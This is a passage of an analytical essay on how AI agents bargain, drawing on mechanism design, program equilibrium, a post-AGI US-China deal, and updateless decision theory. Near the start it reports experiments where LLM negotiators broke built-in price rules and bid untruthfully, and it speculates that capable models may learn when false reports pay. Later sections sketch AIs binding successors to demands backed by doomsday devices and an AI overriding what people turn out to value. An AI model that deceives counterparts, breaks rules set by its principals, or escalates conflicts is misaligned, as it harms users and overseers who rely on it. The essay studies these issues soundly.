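A model has to follow a built-in rule even when breaking it would be advantageous, and the evidence on whether models do this is indirect. Bergemann and colleagues told their agents never to accept a price beyond their limits. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller still accepted a losing price in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, while o3 never did when negotiating with a copy of itself. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, the middle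 group 0.6% and the most capable group never.

These violations hurt the agent's own side, so they look like mistakes that better models avoid. Those models may also be better at detecting when a false report would help their side.

AI models may not report their values honestly even when honesty is the best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in an auction where bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Over 30 trials each, one model always bid exactly its value. The other usually came close but bid its exact value only 3.3% of the time. The object still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial.

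Later training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to imitate skilled negotiations, and the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. When the same models were then trained by rewarding results, they closed more deals but lost some of that extra share. A developer who taught a model a bargaining rule and then rewarded it for its users' profits might undo the rule in the same way.

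Users' instructions may also matter, but the experiments disagree. In Liang and Xu's study, the patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after controlling for the prices users had asked for. One possible reason for the difference is that Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, so each agent could respond to the other's patience.

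None of these experiments gave an agent a rule that its user would have profited from breaking. A strong trader under the efficient contract is in that position. Until someone tests that case, it seems safer to enforce the rule outside the model. Albayaydh and Zhao's system checks each message against the rules before the other agent receives it. AP2 requires merchants to check mandates with deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of the sale. Checks like these can hold an agent to a price table, but they can't show whether the value it reported was true.

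### Private information that the other side can verify

If agents could prove their users' types, the mechanism would no longer need to reward honest reporting. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study what agents could achieve if they could read each other's programs and choose the conditions under which they reveal verified information.

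Their work builds on *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects if it is not. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other's program would defect.

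Françoise Forges extended this idea to private information in 2013, but her players could not prove their types, so any agreement still had to give them a reason to be honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton add verified disclosure, which works as follows:

1. Each party learns its type and submits a program.
2. Each program reads the others. If they are the agreed programs, it reveals its party's true type to them.
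3. The programs carry out the action agreed for that combination of types.
4. If one party has submitted a different program, the others share their types among themselves but not with that party. They then act to keep its payoff as low as possible.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this arrangement can support exactly the feasible outcomes in which every type expects at least as much as it would get under the punishment in step 4. The honesty constraint disappears because a party cannot claim a false type; it can only withhold its true one, which counts as a deviation. The participation constraint still applies at the interim date, because the parties already know their types when they submit their programs. Signing early instead keeps the honesty constraint and relaxes the participation constraint.

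The plan to split the difference works for Myerson's traders if their types are verified, since it failed only because weak traders could pose as strong. When a strong and a weak trader meet under that plan, each makes $10.

| | Must honesty pay? | Must every informed type be willing? | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Joint average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best voluntary plan** | Yes | Yes | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
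| **Efficient contract signed early** | Yes | No | A loss of $2.50 | $37.50 | $35 |
| **Splitting the difference with verified types** | No | Yes | $5 | $30 | $35 |

In this example, strong traders would prove their type without any conditions, because proof gets them a better price. A trader who offered no proof would then look weak, so everyone's type would become known.

Conditional disclosure helps when proving one fact would also reveal another that the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. One could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. It therefore refuses, and they fight. With conditional disclosure, it can admit the inspectors only if the other country has committed not to exploit what they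 find.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would be fragile, since two developers are unlikely to write identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the other program to see what it would do. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so each occasionally cooperates without checking, which ends the loop. A cheater can exploit this, but if the chance of cooperating unchecked is 1%, the cheater can expect to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

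DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no AI system at the time could meet these conditions. An agent would have to prove that the program it shows is the one that controls its behavior, without exposing the private information stored alongside that program. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose. Developers who train their agents separately may also produce commitments that the other side's agents cannot read. Current standards favor opacity, since the A2A specification lists "opaque execution" as a principle, meaning that agents can work together without sharing their internal plans.

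Ordinary trade poses a further problem, because an agent's program and instructions show only what its user told it, which may be false. In Project Deal, sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, and Anthropic traced almost all of the difference to the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Some of them may have owned better things. But a user who expects the agent to disclose its instructions has a strong reason to exaggerate to it, so the honesty constraint then applies to what the user tells the agent. Verification works better for facts that leave outside evidence, such as a supplier's costs, than for what a snowboard is worth to its owner.

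### Deals between rivals who are equally uncertain

Governments and AI developers can also sign agreements on their own behalf and bear the results themselves. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for some early deals of this kind. It concerns a possible "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own development, and its main example is a race between the United States and China.

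Without a deal, two countries race, and each has an even chance of winning. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the race is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units.

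The other rows of the table use Forethought's formulas for less even odds.

| Chance that the US wins | Certain amount the US would accept instead of racing | Certain amount China would accept | Left over from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both countries as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. If the odds are even today and news will soon move them to 90–10 either way, waiting for the news reduces the expected gain from a deal from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the starting odds. The country that is behind has more reason to hurry, and it can offer the leader a larger share in return for signing now.

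The gain comes entirely from insurance. A country that cared only about the average amount would value the race at 5,000.5 units and would have no reason to share, unless the race itself was costly. The case for a deal therefore depends heavily on how averse governments are to risk on this scale, which nobody has measured.

The uncertainty in this example is also shared, since both countries know the odds and neither knows anything the other doesn't. They have no types to report and there are no information rents, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. The deal fails if they wait too long, as it did for the farmers who heard the forecast before they could agree to share their harvest.

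Private information would bring back the earlier difficulties. A country that secretly knew it had a 95% chance of winning would want at least 6,310 units, so it would refuse an even split. Its rival would have to wonder what any proposal revealed. An AI company with an unannounced breakthrough would be in the same position as that country, so rivals have to sign before their private knowledge diverges.

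### Enforcing the deal and getting out of it

Once a country is sure to win, it gets 5,000 units by keeping the agreement and 10,000 by breaking it. Forethought notes that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a country that could gain decisive power over everyone else. It discusses several possible remedies:

- **Balanced growth.** The countries grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Each must be able to observe the other's progress, and no single violation can be decisive.
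- **Short terms.** The countries agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate, but they may race to be the stronger side when it ends.
- **Self-commitment.** Each country gives an AI system the power to penalize its own government for breaking the deal. The other country has to verify that the system would really do so.
- **A joint enforcer.** The countries build an independent force, controlled by AI systems that they have designed together.

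Forethought is unsure whether any of these would work but is more hopeful than not. Enforcement does not have to be perfect. If the agreement had only a 50% chance of holding, and the countries otherwise returned to an even race, it would still be worth as much to each country as receiving about 707 units for certain, seven times the value of the race alone. But a country that slowed down because it trusted the agreement might no longer have an even chance in the race if the agreement collapsed.

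Private deals could rely on courts, but Forethought doubts that courts would enforce a promise of income from a windfall that may never arrive. It also worries that people will sign before they understand what they are giving up. One safeguard would be to cap the share of their future resources that people can stake, for example at 10%. Another would be a clause that voids the deal if an agreed-upon AI model later judges that it was poorly conceived.

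The wording of such a clause matters because one side of an insurance contract always pays more than it receives and regrets the deal afterwards. If regret were enough to void the contract, either party could leave after learning its type, and the insurance would disappear. The test in Forethought's version is whether the deal was a serious mistake given what the parties could have known when they signed. This protects a party that misunderstood the terms but still binds one that understood them and was unlucky.

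### Competition law

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on, an obstacle that states do not face. A written agreement between rival developers on how their agents divide gains would be especially risky, because it would directly affect the prices their customers pay.

Developers also have the most to gain from sharing risks while none of them is clearly ahead, but this is also when regulators have the most reason to want them to compete. A marketplace that sets a bargaining rule for its own users needs no agreement with its competitors. It could charge users a subscription in advance, which makes an efficient rule acceptable to those who make many deals.

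## Updateless agents and the deal they would have signed

The longtime owner of a painting can no longer commit before learning its value, but he could still act as if he had signed a contract in time. An *updateless agent* follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything, even after observations make another action look better. Two such agents might carry out the contract they would have signed, without signing it or needing a court to enforce it.

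The idea developed on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss how AI systems should make decisions. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the two founding posts to March and August 2009.

### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) describes a puzzle. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

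Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. Nesov rules this out by having you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, which puts you in the position of the painting's owner.

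The August post, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), proposed a decision procedure that pays. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version of it, which works as follows:

1. The agent considers every policy f, where a policy says what to do after each possible observation.
2. For each one it calculates EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E). Here E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values it.
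3. It picks the policy with the highest total.
4. When an observation arrives, it does what that policy says and calculates nothing further.

An updateless agent still uses information. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the color of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy is to predict red with a probability equal to the share of red balls left, so after one red ball the agent predicts red with probability 4/9, as an ordinary learner would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when an action taken in one branch affects what happens in another. An updateless seller therefore finds out whether he is strong or weak and can report it, as an efficient contract requires, but he doesn't treat the news as a reason to leave.

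### Sophisticated and resolute sellers

Philosophers had already studied people whose plans become unattractive halfway through. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will do later and adopts only plans he will carry out. A *resolute* chooser, in Edward McClennen's sense, carries out the plan he adopted even when a later step has become harmful.

Under the fully efficient contract for Myerson's traders, a strong trader expects to lose $2.50 and a weak one expects to gain $37.50, for an average gain of $17.50. A sophisticated seller foresees that he would walk out if he were strong, so he either settles for the best voluntary plan, which is worth $16.67 to him, or leaves a deposit that he would forfeit by walking out. A resolute seller doesn't need a deposit because he would keep to the contract even if he were strong.

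David Gauthier similarly argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* points out that such views are limited because plans and dispositions cover only the situations someone considered when forming them. An updateless agent instead works out, in each new situation, what it would have been good to commit to. The essay's closest match in academic philosophy is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which people should act as they would earlier have bound themselves to act.

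The best-known objection is a case called Bomb, which the essay retells. You must take one of two boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter. The left box contains a bomb, which you can see. Omega, a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right box. Updateless reasoning can recommend taking the left box and burning to death, because people with that policy almost always find the left box empty. The philosopher William MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection.

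*Reframing* answers by separating the question of which act is rational now from the question of which act it would have been good to bind oneself to. Someone could think taking the bomb is irrational and still want to become a person who would take it. This distinction is useful for trade, where the stakes are $2.50 and the practical question is whether anyone would build or become such an agent. A seller who already knows he is strong gains nothing by adopting the policy today. He needed to hold it before he found out, perhaps because a developer built it into the agent that bargains for him.

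### Whether staying is the best policy

Under the prior, the seller expects $17.50 if he stays in the efficient contract whatever his type. But if the buyer always stays, the seller can do better by leaving whenever he is strong. He then expects $37.50 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $18.75. The table gives the average payoffs if traders who stay report honestly.

| | Buyer always stays | Buyer leaves when strong |
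|---|---|---|
| **Seller always stays** | $17.50 each | Seller $11.25, buyer $18.75 |
| **Seller leaves when strong** | Seller $18.75, buyer $11.25 | $12.50 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each trader does better by leaving when strong, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stayed. So an updateless seller who thinks the buyer's behavior is unrelated to his own policy will leave when strong, as an ordinary seller would. In the mugging, Omega connects its behavior to a person's policy by paying only people who would have paid. The seller will stay only if something similarly connects the buyer's behavior to the seller's policy.

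One possible connection is that the buyer switches to the best voluntary plan whenever she detects a seller who would leave if strong. A policy of leaving if strong is then worth $18.75 to the seller if she doesn't detect it and $16.67 if she does, so staying is the better policy if she detects at least 60% of such sellers. If she refused to deal with them at all, detecting 7% would be enough. But she would lose a profitable trade by refusing, so the seller would have to believe that she, too, keeps to policies after they become unprofitable.

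Buyers have trouble identifying updateless sellers because every seller has a reason to claim to be one, and weak sellers behave the same way whether or not they are updateless. The difference appears only when the seller is strong, which is too late for a buyer who meets him once. Programs that can read each other's code, like those in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme for conditional disclosure, could check in advance. If one AI model bargains for thousands of sellers, buyers could do a cruder check by looking up the model's record, since sellers who leave when strong abandon about half their deals.

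The other possible connection is similarity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning for agents that are part of the world they predict. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similarly built agents will do. Suppose each trader assigns probability c to the other having the same policy, whichever policy that is. Staying is worth 11.25 + 6.25c and leaving is worth 18.75 − 6.25c, so staying is better if c is above 60%. Two copies of one model might easily meet that condition, but models from rival developers might not.

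A discussion in the comments on Dai's post shows how similar agents can fail to cooperate. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect, they should want their AIs to defect too, and an AI that does what its creator would have wanted will defect. Developers who see their design choices as unconnected to a rival's have the same reason to build agents that leave the deal.

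### Whether a weak seller would tell the truth

The efficient contract requires little honesty from weak traders, because its prices give them $37.50 whether they tell the truth or pose as strong. If updateless agents would also be honest when lying would earn them more, they could use a simpler rule and split the difference between their reported values. With honest reports, traders again average $17.50, and no type has a reason to leave.

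The trouble is that a weak trader facing an honest partner gets $45 by lying and only $30 by telling the truth. From the prior, the choice between an honest policy and one of always claiming to be strong looks like this:

| | Buyer is honest | Buyer always claims to be strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is honest** | $17.50 each | Seller $5, buyer $25 |
| **Seller always claims to be strong** | Seller $25, buyer $5 | Nothing for either |

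These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each agent does best by lying if its partner is honest and by being honest if its partner lies.

Similarity helps here too. If c is again the chance that the other trader has the same policy, honesty is worth 5 + 12.5c and lying is worth 25 − 25c, so honesty is better if c is above about 53%.

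A weak seller can reach this conclusion without being updateless. Suppose he already knows he is weak and treats his choice as evidence about what a weak buyer would do. Honesty is worth 10 + 20c to him and lying is worth 45 − 45c, so he tells the truth if c is above 54%. He benefits from this himself, because he may be about to meet one of the weak buyers whose honesty he cares about.

Similarity gives a strong seller no reason to stay in the efficient contract. He loses money to weak buyers, who would stay anyway, and the benefit of his staying goes to the weak seller he might have been. He has to be updateless to stay, whereas similarity alone can make a weak seller honest. Splitting the difference is therefore an easier rule to keep for agents who are confident that they resemble each other.

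### Committing before thinking

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. Similarly, a seller who commits to always claiming to be strong, and makes sure the buyer knows it, leaves her to choose between $5 and nothing. She takes the $5, and he gets $25.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible, even before thinking it through. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to any commitment it learns about in time, so it wants to bind itself before it learns of any. "Early" refers to the order in which an agent learns and decides, since an agent can also lose its advantage by predicting what the other will probably do. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and two agents that do it without knowing about each other may commit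 themselves to a disastrous outcome, as when two traders both commit to claiming to be strong and never trade again.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until it is too late. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not help, because a rival that expected this would demand more.

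Critics of updatelessness conclude that it leaves most bargaining problems unsolved. If an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about a rival, it can respond sensibly, but the rival can exploit that. Refusing to act on such information makes the agent harder to exploit but more likely to end up in conflict. The agent has to decide which information to act on from its prior, when it knows least.

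Defenders reply that this misdescribes the theory. Updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. They also don't have to give in to whoever commits first. They can accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Against the seller who always claims to be strong, a buyer could be honest slightly less than 70% of the time and otherwise claim to be strong herself. The seller's average then falls from $25 to just under the $17.50 he would have had by being honest, so he gains nothing by committing. This policy costs the buyer about $1.50 per encounter.

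The critics accept that updateless agents can learn, but argue that how they respond still depends on their prior, and that different priors lead to different responses. The 70% rule deters a seller who expected it. But a seller who had already committed because he expected buyers to give in loses almost a third of his deals, and the pair's joint gain falls from $30 to about $21. Greater intelligence may not help much either. As a machine improves at Go, it finds humans easier to beat but not a copy of itself, and bargaining with an equally capable rival may be more like playing the copy.

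The critics seem to have the stronger argument on trade. The defenders' rule is good, but it works only between agents who already agree on what result would be fair.

### Which contract they would have signed

A signed contract binds the parties and records what they agreed to. Updateless agents who never met beforehand have no such record. Myerson's traders would both accept the efficient contract ex ante with any flat payment of up to $17.50 in either direction, so the seller might keep to a version that pays him $10 for taking part while the buyer keeps to one that pays her $10.

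Two updateless agents may not share a prior. Harsanyi's imaginary lottery gives all the players the same odds, but two developers could give their agents different ones. Suppose the seller's agent starts out believing it has a 70% chance of being strong. It values the efficient contract at $9.50 and the best voluntary plan at $10, so it would not have signed the contract. A buyer's agent that puts that chance at 50% expects the seller's agent to stay in the contract. Experience won't necessarily make the two agents agree, because each responds to evidence only in ways that are best according to its own prior.

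Agents can also have different ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The two solutions often lie close together, which makes failing to agree on one even more wasteful. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and one's utility is the amount it gets while the other's is the square root of the amount it gets. The Nash solution gives the first party $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it $61.80. If each party insists on the solution that gives it more, their demands exceed $100 by less than $5,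 and both get nothing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a partial remedy that does not require a shared idea of fairness. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the parties bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In the Center's example, one AI's program demands half of the control over a successor, while the other's demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both AIs could add a clause to their programs that if their demands clash, they will fight without the device. Neither side changes its demand, and both suffer less if they fail to agree.

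The parties must also be confident that a milder conflict won't tempt anyone to demand more. Weak traders who expected to revive canceled sales lied more often because a cancellation would hurt them less. The agenda treats the conditions under which each side would want to join such a scheme as an open research question.

### Revising a plan without simply updating

A prior can also omit possibilities the agent has never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study agents that discover such a possibility. Their example is another game of Chicken, in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on, and nothing if she drives on while the predictor swerves.

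1. Alice believes that the predictor foresees her policy and responds sensibly. She plans to drive on whatever happens, expecting the predictor to swerve.
2. The predictor drives on anyway. It now occurs to her that it may be "crazy", meaning that it drives on whatever she does.
3. She asks what probability p she should have given this possibility at the start, had she thought of it. She does not raise p because of what she has just seen.
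4. She compares policies from that corrected starting point. Driving on costs 10p on average, and swerving costs 1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10 and otherwise keeps to her plan.

An ordinary agent in Alice's position would always swerve, since the predictor is already driving on. A closed-minded updateless agent would never swerve and would crash into every crazy predictor. Alice's open-minded approach falls in between. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) defines it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

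This version can be exploited. If p is above 1/10, a sane predictor can deliberately drive on so that Alice thinks of the crazy type and swerves. She then loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version that does not revise a plan when doing so would let someone exploit the agent. They prefer the exploitable version, because the other sometimes requires an agent to follow a policy that is bad by its own current standards. They show that in general no agent can both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior.

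The same steps apply to trade. Suppose that halfway through an efficient contract, it occurs to a seller that some buyers leave whenever they are strong. If a fraction q of buyers do so, always staying is worth $17.50 − $6.25q to him, which is less than the $16.67 from the best voluntary plan once q exceeds about 13%. If he should have estimated q above 13% from the start, that estimate would have led him to reject the contract, so he can abandon it now.

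Only strong sellers will be keen to make discoveries of this kind. An honest open-minded agent has to ask whether it would have drawn the same conclusion if it had been weak. Forethought's clause for voiding bad deals relies on a similar test of what the parties could have known when they signed.

### Paying forever for a self that never existed

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory, gives another reason to revise a prior. In its example, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. By the usual calculation, an updateless agent pays every time.

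A manufacturer whose unit cost turns out to be permanently high is in much the same position. If it loses an average of $2.50 per customer, after 1,000 customers it has given up $2,500 for the sake of a low-cost manufacturer that never existed. A company that is strong in some deals and weak in others recovers its losses, but this one does not.

In Demski's other example, an agent starts out thinking it has an even chance of ending up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents with ordinary, updating policies. An updateless agent will then turn Omega down on Earth, because refusing is part of the policy the lizards reward. A prior broad enough to learn from will include many such possibilities, and the agent cannot dismiss them later just because it has seen no evidence of them.

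Demski suggests treating the branches of the prior as parties to a negotiation, so that the losing branch agrees to pay some of the time but not forever. A critic in the comments objects that this doesn't remove the conflict, because for any piece of information, an agent either acts on it and risks exploitation, or ignores it and keeps its first opinion. Demski replies that in a repeated problem an agent can do some of each. That would let a high-cost manufacturer honor the contract for a while and then stop, but customers who foresaw the stopping point would have less reason to offer the contract.

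Another proposal is for the agent to ignore its observations when choosing a policy but update on computations, meaning anything it can work out by thinking. Such an agent would pay Omega if Omega had used a coin toss, but not if Omega had used a digit of pi that the agent had since calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it should be less inclined to race to commit early.

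Critics doubt that all agents would agree on what counts as observing and what counts as calculating, or that rivals would give up the advantage of committing before they think. Trade raises a further difficulty, because people often learn what something is worth by calculating it. An AI agent that values a company from accounts it has held all along learns its type by thinking. Under this proposal, it would act on the result and walk out of the deal if its bargaining position turned out to be strong.

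### When the type is what the agent wants

So far, a seller's type could have been a fact about his circumstances, such as the cost of replacing the object, but it could also be a fact about his tastes. If he has always loved the painting, the weak seller he is supposed to share the gains with is somebody with different values, not an earlier version of himself.

An AI that has to learn what its users want starts out not knowing which values it will serve. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) considers an AI that initially thinks humans are equally likely to value only puppies or only rainbows, and learns which within three seconds. A universe filled with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies, and one filled with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows. The AI has one universe to fill in either case. In a second version of the example, people care as much about what the AI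 would have made if humans had wanted the other thing as they do about what it actually makes.

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Always make puppies** | 45 | 90 |
| **Always make rainbows** | 50 | 100 |
| **Make whatever people turn out to value** | 95 | 95 |

In the second case, an updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. One commenter argued that this is correct, since making rainbows is the easier way to satisfy someone who cares about both worlds equally. Demski answered that if people truly value puppies, the policy is an avoidable catastrophe for them.

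The result also depends on a choice of units. If puppies were worth 110 instead of 90, always making puppies would score 110, always making rainbows 100 and following people's values 105, so the AI would make only puppies. Neither set of values determines how many puppies equal a rainbow. Myerson's traders avoid this problem because every type values a dollar equally, so it is meaningful to average a $37.50 gain and a $2.50 loss.

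Demski's solution is to let the hypotheses about values bargain. Each hypothesis is guaranteed at least its expected value under an AI that simply updated, and the AI then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains above that level. Changing the units of one hypothesis does not affect which policy wins. In the example, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the AI makes whatever people turn out to value. The method has trouble when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, because no policy can benefit both. The product is then zero for every acceptable policy, and the AI has no reason to make improvements that would help the rest.

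Applying the guarantee to a seller's types would undo the benefit of being updateless. A strong seller who updates can keep the object and lose nothing, so the bargain could never require him to accept an expected loss of $2.50. This would restore the interim participation constraint, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. A developer who wanted the guarantee for values and the efficient contract for circumstances would have to decide whether a seller's $80 valuation is a value or a circumstance.
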